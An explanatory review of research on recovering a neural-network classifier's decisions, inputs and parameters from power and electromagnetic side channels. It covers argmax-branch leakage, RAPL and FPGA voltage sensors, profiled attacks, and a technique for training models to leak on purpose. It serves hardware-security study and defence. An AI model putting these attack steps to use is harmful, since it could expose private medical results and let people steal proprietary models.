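# Recovering a Classifier's Decisions from Its Power Consumption: The Threat to Private Data and Proprietary Models

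## Classifiers, their outcomes and what a power trace records

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A hospital might use one to label scans "malignant" or "benign", and a car might use one to identify pedestrians, vehicles and road signs in its camera footage. Many classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network on labelled examples and then copy it onto the cloud server, phone, cheap microcontroller or other machine that will run it.

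A network performs a long series of multiplications, additions and comparisons each time it runs, and the chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes. Anyone who records the power can therefore learn things about the computation that the device never sends out. Security engineers call such a physical by-product a side channel; other examples are electromagnetic emission and running time. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) point out in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* that suppressing a model's output does not suppress the computation that produced it.

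### From an input to an outcome

Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, describe a small network for reading handwritten digits whose steps are fairly typical. The input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 255. The first layer is a convolution. The chip slides each of 64 different 3-by-3 grids of weights across the picture, multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them at each position, and adds up the products. Later layers shrink the results by keeping only the largest number in each small window, convert every value to −1 or +1, and run a second convolution. The remaining 3,136 numbers feed two fully connected layers, one of 500 neurons and one of ten.

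A neuron is a simple calculation, which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, write as follows:

output = activation(sum of (weight × input) + bias)

The activation is a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterward. The network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers.

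The last layer has one neuron per class, and its outputs are the scores, or logits. Many networks pass the scores through softmax, a function that turns K scores x₁ to x_K into K probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = e^(x_j) / (e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_K))

For instance, softmax turns scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The argmax step then compares the numbers and returns the position of the highest. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a device that needs only the label can skip softmax. The digit network skips it, and the largest of its ten outputs gives the digit directly.

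That digit is the inference outcome, the class that the trained network assigns to this input. It sometimes differs from the input class, which is the digit the person actually wrote. Moini and colleagues report 98.24% accuracy on test images, so the two differ for roughly 18 images in every 1,000.

### Why power depends on data

A digital chip holds bits as voltages, low for 0 and high for 1. To change a bit, the chip must charge or discharge a short stretch of wire and the transistors attached to it, and that takes current. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, give addition as an example: more transistors may switch when a circuit adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00. The usual formula for this switching power is

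P = αCV²f

Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, define α as the activity factor, C as the load capacitance, V as the supply voltage and f as the clock frequency. The activity factor is the fraction of the time that transistors are switching, and the load capacitance is roughly how much charge the wires and gates take up per volt. The chip's design fixes C, and V and f usually stay steady over a short computation. But α changes from one clock cycle to the next depending on the bits involved, so an attacker looks mostly for variation in α in a trace.

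Chips also leak some current when nothing switches. In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues treat this static power as much smaller than switching power. But Sanjaya and colleagues note that with today's very small transistors it can rival switching power, for example in embedded devices with a lot of memory. They add that static power can also depend on data, and cite an attack that recovered a complete encryption key from 1,500 static power traces.

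An outsider does not know the capacitance of every wire, so attackers work with a rough stand-in, which they call a leakage model. Two are common:

- The Hamming weight of a binary number is the count of its 1 bits. For 10110010 it is 4.
- The Hamming distance between two binary numbers is the count of positions at which they differ. Between 10110010 and 11011001 it is 5, so a register that goes from one value to the other flips five bits.

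Batina and colleagues associate the Hamming weight with microcontrollers and the Hamming distance with graphics processors and custom and reprogrammable chips. Both models are crude. In eight-bit binary, a score of 127 is 01111111, with a Hamming weight of 7, and a score of 128 is 10000000, with a Hamming weight of 1, so processing two almost equal scores can draw noticeably different amounts of power. Power still depends on the Hamming weight on large processors as well as small ones. Lipp and colleagues repeated one multiplication instruction on an Intel server chip, keeping one number fixed at 8 and varying the Hamming weight of the other between 0 and 64, and found that the energy readings shifted with the Hamming weight.

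The differences are small next to the noise. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 encryptions on a smart card and sorted the traces by the value of a single bit in an intermediate result. When the card computed that bit, the average reading was 116.9 units for the traces where the bit was 1 and 121.9 where it was 0, with a standard deviation of about ten in each group. One reading is therefore weak evidence about the bit. An average over many traces is much better evidence, because its random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of traces. Averaging 100 traces reduces the noise from about ten units to about one, which makes a five-unit gap easy to detect.

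An attacker trying to recover an encryption key can average over thousands of runs because the key stays the same. An inference outcome belongs to one input, so the attacker has only a single trace from which to recover it, unless the device processes the same input repeatedly, as Moini and colleagues assume for surveillance video.

### How an attacker obtains a trace

A power trace is a series of measurements of a device's power use during one run of a program. The oldest method uses a resistor and an oscilloscope. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, describes inserting a small resistor, such as 50 ohms, into the chip's supply or ground line. The voltage across the resistor divided by its resistance gives the current, and the current multiplied by the supply voltage gives the power. If the run lasts one millisecond and the oscilloscope samples five million times a second,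 the trace has 5,000 points.

Modern instruments are far faster. In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) sampled the power consumption of a neural-network accelerator 2.5 billion times a second. The signal at their resistor was a few millivolts, about the same size as the noise, so they had to use an amplified version. These measurements require access to the circuit board, which is easy to get if the target is a smart camera or wearable sensor that the attacker can buy or pick up. For machines in a data centre, Wei and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider at the company that designed the accelerator or the one that hosts it.

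Software can replace the oscilloscope on some computers. Intel processors contain energy counters, called the Running Average Power Limit interface or RAPL, that help keep the chip within its power and temperature limits. Lipp and colleagues found that the counter for the processor cores updates every 50 microseconds and the counter for the whole package every millisecond. These intervals are coarse. The accelerator that Wei and colleagues measured finished its work in about 70 microseconds, which would leave time for one or two RAPL readings. But the attacker needs no equipment, and at the time any ordinary user on a Linux machine could read the counters from a file.

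This is no longer true on updated systems. Intel's *2020.2 IPU* (2020), a November security advisory, announced changes to the Linux driver and to the processors' microcode. Oberhuber (2025), in lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, explains why Intel needed both. The Linux patch stops ordinary users from reading the counters, but it does not protect SGX, Intel's technology for protected memory regions, which must withstand even a hostile operating system. For that case, the microcode replaces the measured energy figure with a modelled one that no longer varies with the data. An attacker who wants to use RAPL today therefore generally needs administrator rights, and may find the readings useless.

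The sensor can also be inside the chip itself if the chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic the customer can rewire. Cloud companies rent these out. Two circuits on one FPGA share a power supply, so heavy switching in one slightly lowers the voltage for the other, which slows its logic. An attacker can measure this slowdown with a time-to-digital converter, a circuit that sends a signal down a chain of delay elements and records how far it gets within one clock cycle. According to Moini and colleagues, the steps of the chain are 5 to 25 picoseconds apart, and the sensor gives a reading every cycle. They ran one beside a neural network on Amazon's cloud FPGAs.

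The attacker does not need to touch the hardware but must be able to use part of the same chip, which commercial clouds do not currently allow. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) acknowledge in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* that Amazon still allocates each FPGA to one customer at a time, in both its older F1 and newer F2 machines. They study shared FPGAs because researchers have built systems for sharing them and cloud providers are exploring the idea.

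### How an attacker reads it

Simple power analysis means reading information directly from the shape of one or a few traces. It works best where the data change the sequence of instructions. Kocher and colleagues show two traces of the same stretch of code, one in which the processor takes a jump and one in which it does not, and the traces visibly differ at a single clock cycle. They also warn about comparisons that end in a conditional branch, which is relevant to argmax because it is a series of comparisons.

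Correlation power analysis finds a fixed secret by testing guesses against many power traces. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes the procedure for neural networks. To recover one weight, the attacker records traces for many known inputs. For each candidate value, the attacker computes its products with the inputs, converts them into predicted power with a leakage model such as the Hamming weight, and correlates the predictions with the measurements. The candidate with the strongest correlation is the best guess. The method requires the secret to stay fixed while the inputs vary, so it suits weights but not inference outcomes, which change with the input.

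In a profiled attack, the attacker first records many traces from a similar device that he or she controls. The attacker knows the correct label for each of these traces, and uses them to fit a statistical or machine-learning model that maps traces to labels. The attacker then applies this model to traces from the victim's device. Profiling suits inference outcomes because, after enough training, the model may need only one trace from the victim. However, profiling requires stronger assumptions about the attacker. Sanjaya and Mishra, for example, assume that the attacker owns a board with the same hardware configuration, knows the network's architecture, and has data resembling the victim's training data.

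### What there is to steal

A trace may carry information about five different secrets:

- the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect;
- the parameters, that is, the weights and biases;
- the input, such as a patient's scan or a photograph of a face;
- the training data, where the usual question is membership inference, or whether a given person's record was among the training examples;
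- the inference outcome.

The literature on side-channel attacks against neural networks often lists only three targets and omits the model's outputs. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) names the architecture, the parameters and the inputs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts the field into the same three categories, although it cites a cache attack that extracts model outputs and a timing attack that predicts the classification.

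Part of the reason may be that the outcome is easy to confuse with the input class. Etim and colleagues motivate their work with a scenario in which a cloud customer runs a medical model and a neighbour on the same chip learns whether the scans are "malignant" or "benign" without seeing the model's output. But the victim circuit in their experiment contains only the first convolution layer, so it computes no scores and reaches no decision. The attackers recover an approximate image from the power readings and classify it with their own networks, which gives them evidence about the input class.

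Suppose the hospital's model mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue. An attacker who reconstructs the scan may well conclude "malignant", while one who recovers the model's decision gets "benign", the same result the doctor sees on the screen. The two answers differ only when the model is wrong, so with a classifier that is 98% accurate, an attack on the input class and an attack on the outcome will score almost the same in experiments. Sanjaya and Mishra distinguish the two by assuming that the attacker knows a record's true class but not the label the model predicts for it.

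### Two meanings of "intellectual property"

The phrase has two senses in this field, and *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) uses both. In the first, it means the trained model. The model's owner may have spent heavily on private data, computing time and custom training methods, and a rival who obtains the architecture and parameters can make a working copy without those costs. Owners commonly protect such a model as a trade secret, which has value only while it stays secret.

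The other sense is the "IP core", a ready-made circuit design, such as a neural-network accelerator, that one company sells to others for use in their chips. Cores can be targets of attack, and Etim and colleagues cite work that reverse-engineered encrypted accelerator cores through their side channels. Moini and colleagues also warn that a core from an untrusted supplier could contain a hidden sensor, so a company may unknowingly install one even on an FPGA that it shares with no one.

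### From keys to decisions

Kocher (1998) announced simple and differential power analysis that June in *Differential Power Analysis*, a message to a mailing list. His later paper with Jaffe and Jun reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products. Cryptographic keys remained the main target for the next two decades.

Neural networks became a target of power analysis in 2018. Wei and colleagues reconstructed images of handwritten digits from an accelerator's power consumption, with up to 89% recognition accuracy. Batina and colleagues recovered a network's layers, activation functions and weights from the power consumption and electromagnetic emissions of the microcontroller running it. That same year, *An Inside Job* showed that sensors made from ordinary FPGA logic could extract encryption keys from inside the chip.

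The outcome became a target in its own right in 2022, when Majumdar, Samavatian and Teodorescu, in *Characterizing Side-Channel Leakage of DNN Classifiers though Performance Counters*, set out to recover a classifier's decision and stated that no earlier study had done so. Membership inference from physically measured power is more recent; Sanjaya and Mishra published their attack on embedded devices in October 2026.

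## How a classifier's decision shows up in power consumption

Argmax, the last step of a classification, is the only step that handles the decision itself. Earlier steps handle the scores or the numbers used to compute them. The most direct sign of the decision is therefore at the end of a power trace, and earlier signs are less direct.

### The argmax loop

On a microcontroller, argmax is usually a short loop. The program takes the first score as the current maximum and goes through the others in order. Whenever a score beats the current maximum, the program stores that score and its position:

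```
best = score[0]
label = 0
for i = 1 to 9:
    if score[i] > best:
        best = score[i]
        label = i
```

Suppose a digit classifier produces these ten scores:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| New maximum? | start | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

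The lines inside the "if" run only at classes 2 and 7, so those two passes through the loop have a different power pattern from the other seven and usually take slightly longer. An attacker who can tell the two kinds of pass apart can see that the last update happened on the seventh pass, which means the prediction is class 7. If there is no update, no class beat the starting score and the prediction is class 0. A medical model with only two classes makes a single comparison, so whether that one branch was taken reveals the diagnosis.

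The earlier update shows that class 2 scored higher than classes 0 and 1, and the four passes without an update show that classes 3 to 6 did not beat it. Class 2 was therefore the network's best candidate among the first seven classes. Class 9 scored higher than class 2, at 3.0, but the attacker cannot see this because class 9 comes after the winner and causes no update. How much of the ranking leaks thus depends on the winner's position, and when class 0 wins, the attacker learns nothing about the order of the other classes.

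Wu, Wu and colleagues used this pattern to read the predicted digit in *Cracking the AI Nut*, a poster at the 2025 CHES conference on cryptographic hardware. They ran a ten-class handwritten-digit network on an STM32F407VG, a common microcontroller. They recorded its power consumption with CrackNuts, a measurement platform they built, and applied simple power analysis to the argmax step. On their traces they mark the final update of the maximum as the point of attack and the earlier updates as irrelevant, which is true for an attacker who wants only the label. They propose shuffling the order of the classes as a defence.

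The poster is good evidence that the pattern exists on this chip, but it does not report how often an attacker would read the digit correctly. The team's later paper, *Shuffled-ArgMax* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does not settle this either. It uses the same power pattern to time voltage glitches, brief disturbances of the chip's supply that make it miscalculate. Its headline figure of 56.92% is the rate at which glitches forced the unprotected classifier to return a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

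Other work supports the idea that branches on small chips are visible in a power trace. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) examined a division routine on an 8-bit ATmega328P microcontroller. The routine performs an extra subtraction for each 1 bit in the result, and each extra subtraction produces a double peak in the trace. Maji et al. recovered the pixels of input images exactly by reading these peaks. They also list argmax among the functions whose running time leaks information about the numbers being processed.

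### Leakage without a branch

A programmer or compiler can remove the branch by using instructions that select the larger of two numbers and take the same time whichever is larger. The passes then no longer differ in length, but the chip still has to load and compare every score.

*When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2023) studies these loads through electromagnetic emissions rather than power. The target was a digit classifier on an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller, built with NNOM, an open-source library for running networks on such chips. NNOM's softmax function first searches for the maximum, much like the loop above. It stores the highest score but not its position, and it starts from −257, below any possible 8-bit score, so class 0 always triggers an update. In the machine code, each pass loads one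 score into a register, extends it to 32 bits, loads the current maximum into another register and compares the two.

An attacker has a chance to observe a score each time the chip loads it. Batina and colleagues explain that a microcontroller precharges its data bus, the set of wires that carries values from memory, before each load. The number of wires that change during the load then follows the Hamming weight of the value. The chip loads a high score repeatedly, first as a score and then as the current maximum. In the example above, it would load 2.5 as the maximum in five passes and 6.1 in two. This repetition occurs partly because Coqueret and colleagues compiled their program without optimisation. An optimising compiler would probably keep the maximum in a register.

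Whole-number scores help the attacker in another way, because computers normally store negative integers in two's complement, which fills the unused upper bits with ones. As a 32-bit number, +5 has two 1 bits and −5 has 31. Training pushes one score up and keeps the others low, so the highest score is often positive while many of the others are negative, and their Hamming weights can differ widely. The sign has much less effect on the Hamming weight of floating-point scores, where it takes up a single bit.

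NNOM's softmax also leaves out every score more than 8 below the maximum when it computes the probabilities. The amount of computation after the search for the maximum therefore depends on how many classes scored close to it, which hints at the model's confidence. Coqueret and colleagues went on to recover the scores themselves, but some leaked far more than others. The signal-to-noise ratio (the variance caused by the score divided by the variance of the noise) peaked at 0.23 for class 0 but only about 0.015 for classes 6 and 7.

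The scores exist before argmax or softmax begins, because the last layer has to compute them. It builds each one as a running sum, adding one product of a weight w and an input x at a time:

new sum = old sum + w × x

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath et al., 2026) describes the two usual models of how a multiply-and-add step leaks information, in which power consumption follows either the Hamming weight of the sum or the Hamming distance between the old sum and the new one. The final sum for each class, including its bias, is that class's score. The fully connected network that Sanjaya and Mishra attacked has 32 inputs to its last layer and ten classes, so computing the scores takes 320 of these steps, while argmax takes about ten comparisons. The steps also overlap in the power trace. On a Cortex-M4 processor, *Double Strike* (2026) found that information about a weight leaked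 during its own multiply-and-add step, the next one, or both.

A defence that protects only argmax would not remove any of this leakage. Sanjaya and Mishra similarly observed that membership-inference leakage peaked near argmax but extended over the last few layers.

### Earlier layers

The activity of a convolution or hidden layer can differ from class to class, even though the layer does not compute the decision. *HAWC-Leak* (2026), which identifies the type of program running on an FPGA from its power consumption, attributes most of the variation in an image-recognition accelerator's power to the data passing through its convolution and pooling circuits. Some of this variation comes from how many bits flip. For example, in the first layer of the digit-recognition network that Moini and colleagues attacked, digit pixels and background pixels cause different numbers of bits to flip.

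The differences are larger where the program does different work for different data. A simple example is the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Maji and colleagues found that ReLU took fewer cycles on the ATmega328P for positive numbers than for negative ones. Sanjaya and colleagues describe an attack that instead detected the sign from energy use, by running ReLU repeatedly and reading Intel's RAPL counters. The readings formed a separate cluster for each sign. The signs of a layer's values show which of its neurons responded to the input, and images of the same class tend to activate similar neurons.

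When a program skips zeros, the amount of work it does depends on that pattern. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so some programs save energy by not fetching the weight or performing the multiplication. Suppose 32 hidden neurons feed ten classes. If ReLU sets 20 of the neurons to zero, the last layer needs 120 multiplications. If it sets only 12 to zero, the layer needs 200. The same happens in the first layer with images on a black background. A handwritten 1 usually covers fewer pixels than an 8, so it needs fewer multiplications, and a shorter burst of activity is evidence for a 1. Maji and colleagues could make out handwritten digits just from which inputs the chip skipped.

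Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window of values, using a miniature version of the argmax loop. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) traced a timing leak on Intel processors to this loop in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The code checks the values in order and stores a new maximum and its position whenever it finds a larger value. A window containing 1, 2, 3, 4 in that order causes four updates, while one containing 4, 3, 2, 1 causes only one, although the output is 4 both times. The total number of updates across all windows depends on the image and tends to differ between classes, which is why max-pooling separated more pairs of classes than any other layer in their timing measurements. Average pooling adds up every value regardless of order and leaked much less. Shukla and colleagues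 did not measure power, but each extra update also causes extra switching, so the same code should make power consumption depend on the class.

These early signs reveal more about the input than about the decision. If a network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, the first layer processes the pixels of a 4, but the last update in the argmax loop occurs at class 9. Layers in between carry some information about both. Qaiss and colleagues note that data vary less from input to input as they move through a network, because the network discards unneeded details. They treat this as an obstacle, since recovering weights in the deep layers requires varied data. It may help an attacker who wants only the decision, because a larger share of the remaining variation relates to the class.

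### What weakens the signal

The argmax loop is easy to read on a microcontroller because the chip handles one score at a time. An accelerator does many calculations at once, and its power is the sum of all of them. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, split the total into four parts:

P_total = P_data + P_op + P_const + P_noise

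Among the components of power consumption, P_data depends on the values being processed, P_op depends on the operation, and P_const stays constant. When an attacker targets one multiplying unit, the power consumption of the other units acts as noise. In a simulated accelerator with no measurement noise, the signal-to-noise ratio for a single unit approached zero once more than 16 units ran in parallel.

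Parallel hardware can also replace the argmax loop by comparing scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. This takes four rounds for ten classes and leaves no sequence of updates to count. However, Brosch and colleagues' result is about recovering individual weights, and an attacker who wants the class does not have to isolate one unit. If images of one class make many units busier at the same time, the extra power each unit draws adds up in the total consumption.

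Measurement noise is a problem on every platform. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, an attacker needed 5,000 noise-free traces to make a working copy of a simple eight-layer network. A small amount of noise could increase the number of traces needed a hundredfold, and with realistic noise, copying the first layer alone took more than ten million. An attacker trying to recover a single decision usually has far fewer traces to average. Sanjaya and Mishra ran each input five times and averaged the traces, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 2.2.

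Averaging and profiling also require alignment, which means that the targeted operation has to be at the same place in every trace (*BlackJack*, 2023). Sanjaya and Mishra's faster chip ran at 72 million cycles a second and their equipment took 105 million samples a second, or about one and a half samples per cycle, so a shift of even a few samples puts a different instruction in the same place. Skipped zeros and data-dependent ReLU times cause such shifts because they change when argmax begins. Sanjaya and Mishra therefore searched each trace for the pattern that marks the end of a run, aligned the traces there, and kept the last 20,000 samples on one chip and the last 10,000 on the other. Alignment matters less to attackers who read the argmax loop by eye, because they can count the passes within a single trace.

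Laboratory set-ups often make this easier than it would be in the field. Both Coqueret and colleagues and Maji and colleagues used a trigger, a signal to the oscilloscope that the targeted computation is starting. Maji and colleagues also kept the chip's other components, such as its serial interface and data converters, inactive while the network ran. They argue that this is realistic because a device normally collects its data before classifying it. That is plausible for a simple sensor, but less so for a device that communicates or handles interrupts while it classifies.

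On a shared FPGA, a voltage sensor registers the combined activity of the whole chip. Etim and colleagues therefore synchronised their measurements with the start of the victim's run, when the first layer is processing the image. Their victim circuit computed only one filter of that layer, and a complete accelerator would add much more switching to the readings.

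## Experiments that recovered the class from traces

Researchers have attacked classifiers running on a desktop processor, a microcontroller, a Raspberry Pi and several FPGA designs. In experiments with ten classes, where a random guess is right about 10% of the time, they identified the right class in 26.6% to 96.3% of cases. These figures are hard to compare because the experiments used different signals, some averaged several runs of the same input, and some recovered the class of the input rather than the network's decision.

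### The profiling procedure

All of these experiments use profiled attacks. In the laboratory the work usually comes down to five steps:

1. Run the classifier on thousands of inputs, record a trace for each, and label each trace with a class.
2. Align the traces.
3. Reduce each trace to fewer numbers.
4. Train a second classifier, the attack classifier, to predict the label from the reduced trace.
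5. Test the attack classifier on traces that played no part in its training.

In the first step, the experimenter can label each trace with the network's own prediction, so that the attack targets the outcome, or with the true class, so that it targets the input class. The other steps are the same.

Sanjaya and Mishra reduced each trace from 20,000 samples to 50 numbers. They first put every point of the trace on the same scale by subtracting that point's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of points that vary most from trace to trace, and kept the first 50 combinations. Majumdar and colleagues instead cut each trace into windows and recorded each window's mean, standard deviation and slope. Some attacks feed the whole trace to a neural network, which needs much more computing power because a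 trace may have millions of samples.

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. With K equally common classes, a random guess is right 1/K of the time. If some classes are more common than others, the fairer baseline is the score from always naming the most common one. The size of the test set matters too. For an accuracy p measured on n traces, the margin of error is roughly

±2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

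With 1,000 test traces, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points at an accuracy of 40% and 1.6 points at 93%. A gap of two or three points between experiments of this size is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Energy readings from a desktop processor

Majumdar and colleagues ran two image classifiers on a 3 GHz Intel Core i5 and read the RAPL energy counter for the processor cores. They tested VGG16, a large convolutional network, on 10,000 photographs from 100 classes of the ImageNet collection, and DenseNet on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour images in ten classes. They recorded five traces for each picture.

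The attack on VGG16 used only the part of the trace in which the last layer runs. The attack classifier identified the correct class about 93% of the time among ten classes and more than 50% of the time among 100, where a random guess would be right 1% of the time. Counts of cache misses and mispredicted branches from the same runs gave 84% and 76% accuracy for ten classes, so energy was the most revealing of the three signals.

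The result is surprising because the counter is so coarse. VGG16's last layer multiplies 4,096 values by weights for each of 1,000 classes. These multiplications, about 4.1 million in total, probably take a desktop processor around a millisecond. The counter updates every 50 microseconds, so a trace of this layer may have only a few dozen distinct readings. Majumdar and colleagues write that further work is needed to understand why the correlation exists.

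DenseNet leaked less, and the attack recovered the class with an accuracy of up to 50%. Its input images are about 49 times smaller, so it finishes sooner and the attack collects fewer readings. Majumdar and colleagues compensated by including earlier layers. Using the last 30 layers instead of only the last one more than doubled the accuracy from cache misses.

They also report an "oracle combined" accuracy of 99% for ten classes and more than 75% for 100. The oracle counts as correct whenever at least one of the three attack classifiers (energy, cache or branch) gives the right answer. A real attacker would not know which classifier to believe when they disagree. Even three classifiers that guessed at random among ten classes would reach an oracle accuracy of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The reported oracle accuracy does show that the three classifiers make different mistakes, so a realistic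 way of combining them might do better than energy alone, but Majumdar and colleagues do not test one.

The 93% may also not apply to new photographs. Majumdar and colleagues refer to "unseen inputs" in their introduction, but only to unseen traces when they describe their method and results. In a separate test with 50 classes, they trained on one, two, three or four traces and got accuracies of 61.7%, 68.3%, 68.9% and 68.8%. They had five traces per photograph, which suggests that they kept the fifth for testing. If so, the same photographs appeared in both training and testing, and the attack classifier could succeed by matching a trace to an earlier trace of the same photograph, which would not help an attacker who wants the diagnosis from a new scan.

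The labels are also ambiguous. Majumdar and colleagues describe them as output classes in one sentence and as the ground truth for each input in another. The paper is usually cited as an attack that recovers the classifier's output, which is clearly what they intended, but the experiment may have recovered the input's true class instead.

The attack would also be harder to carry out today. Majumdar and colleagues read the counter through a Linux device file that only administrators can open by default, and the 2020 Linux patch removed the easier way for ordinary users to read it. An administrator usually doesn't need the attack, because they can read the classifier's answer directly from memory. The exception is a classifier running inside SGX, where Intel's microcode update applies.

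### Power traces from a microcontroller

Sanjaya and Mishra provide better evidence that power reveals the decision itself. They ran a small fully connected network on an STM32F3, the faster of their two microcontrollers. Its inputs were photographs from the ten-class CINIC10 dataset, which they shrank to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels. They recorded the network's predictions in software and trained attack classifiers to recover them from the end of the power trace.

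The best attack classifier was Extra Trees, which combines the votes of 500 randomised decision trees. It identified the target classifier's prediction correctly 62.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always choosing the most common class. The correct class was among its two highest-ranked classes in 87.2% of cases. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 52.2% and 80.5% on the same measures, so the result does not depend on one attack classifier.

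The network's poor accuracy makes this result more informative. Sanjaya and Mishra trained it on only 2,000 images, and it classified 93.9% of those correctly but only 19.0% of new ones. The test mixed familiar and new images, and the network classified 56.5% of them correctly. An attacker who always guessed the true class would therefore have matched the network's prediction 56.5% of the time, less than the 62.2% achieved from power. The traces must carry some information about the network's decision beyond the image's true class.

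The same traces revealed much less about the network's confidence. Sanjaya and Mishra sorted the network's highest probability for each image into eight bands, and the attack classifier found the right band 27.5% of the time, against a baseline of 19.4%. It predicted whether the network had classified an image correctly with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for always answering "correct".

This result covers only one network, one dataset and one chip. Sanjaya and Mishra chose this combination because it was the most vulnerable to membership inference when the attacker could see the network's probabilities. They do not report class recovery for their convolutional networks or their other microcontroller. A product would also use a far more accurate network, which might make the class easier or harder to read; it is unclear which. Someone spying on a patient's device would usually get only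 one run per scan, rather than five to average.

### Voltage readings from inside an FPGA

In the doctoral thesis *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), Meyers (2026) reports recovering classification outcomes from a wider range of networks. Meyers and colleagues, who began publishing these experiments in 2024, used voltage sensors on the same FPGA as the classifier. They built the classifiers with FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA, and all the networks used 1-bit weights.

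The researchers labelled each trace with the network's prediction, trained the attack classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Each trace was an average over ten runs. The table shows how often the attack recovered the prediction at room temperature, both for networks trained normally and for networks that the attacker had trained to leak.

| Network and data | Classes | Ordinary training | Trained to leak |
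|---|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons per hidden layer, handwritten digits | 10 | 67% | 81% |
| 128 neurons per hidden layer, handwritten digits | 10 | 72% | 87% |
| 256 neurons per hidden layer, handwritten digits | 10 | 56% | 89% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 42% | 75% |
| Convolutional, blood cell images | 8 | 73% | 87% |
| 256 neurons per hidden layer, spoken commands | 11 | 71% | 80% |

The ordinary networks leaked a good deal without any help from the attacker. Of these experiments, the blood cell one comes closest to testing a medical classifier. The speech result is harder to judge because Meyers assigned every word outside a list of ten to an "unknown" class. That class may be much larger than the others, and Meyers does not report how often an attacker would be right by always guessing "unknown".

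Averaging 100 runs per input instead of ten helped the ordinary networks only a little. Accuracy on the ordinary 256-neuron network rose from 56% to 62%, and on the version trained to leak it rose from 89% to 96%. The main obstacle with the ordinary network was therefore the overlap between its power patterns for different digits, which averaging cannot remove, rather than noise.

The deliberate training works by separating them. Normally, training minimises a loss, a number that measures the network's classification errors. Meyers adds three terms to it:

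total loss = classification loss + a × pull − b × push + c × corr

All three terms use an estimate of each layer's power consumption, which Meyers calculates by counting bits in the layer's multiplications. "Pull" measures how far the estimated power for one input is from the average, so reducing it is meant to make inputs of the same class look alike. "Push" measures the distance between average patterns. It has a minus sign because the attacker wants it to be large. The last term is

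corr = 1 − rᵀR⁻¹r

where r lists the correlation between each layer's estimated power and the class, and R contains the correlations between the layers. This is the share of the variation in the class label that a linear formula based on the layers' power would fail to explain. The constants a, b and c set the balance between leaking more and classifying well.

The manipulation reduced accuracy only slightly, with the largest drop in the CIFAR-10 network, from 82% to 78%. Retraining did not remove the leak. When Meyers continued training the 256-neuron network normally for 100 more passes through the data, outcome recovery fell only from 89% to 87%. Training designed to undo the manipulation lowered it to 83%.

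This attack requires the victim to use a model that the attacker supplied, for example a free pre-trained one. For a model from an honest source, the figures for ordinary training apply. In both cases the attacker needs a sensor on the same FPGA and must know when each run starts and ends.

Etim and colleagues also describe classifying a victim's inputs directly from on-chip power readings, but this too recovers only the input class.

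### The outcome and the input class side by side

The only experiment that attacks both labels on the same hardware uses electromagnetic emissions rather than power. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*. They held a small antenna near a capacitor on the back of a ZCU104, the same type of FPGA board that Meyers used. The board ran networks compiled with Vitis AI, a commercial tool whose accelerator design is confidential. They recorded 10,000 traces each for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, one per picture, without averaging or aligning them. They then trained a four-layer convolutional network on the raw traces, with 90% for training and validation and 10% for testing.

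| Network and data | Network's own accuracy | Input class recovered | Outcome recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, digits | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% | 92.7% |
| Three-layer convolutional network, digits | 98.8% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| LeNet5, digits | 86.4% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Fully connected network, digits | 84.2% | 45.6% | 44.9% |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 54.7% | 41.0% |

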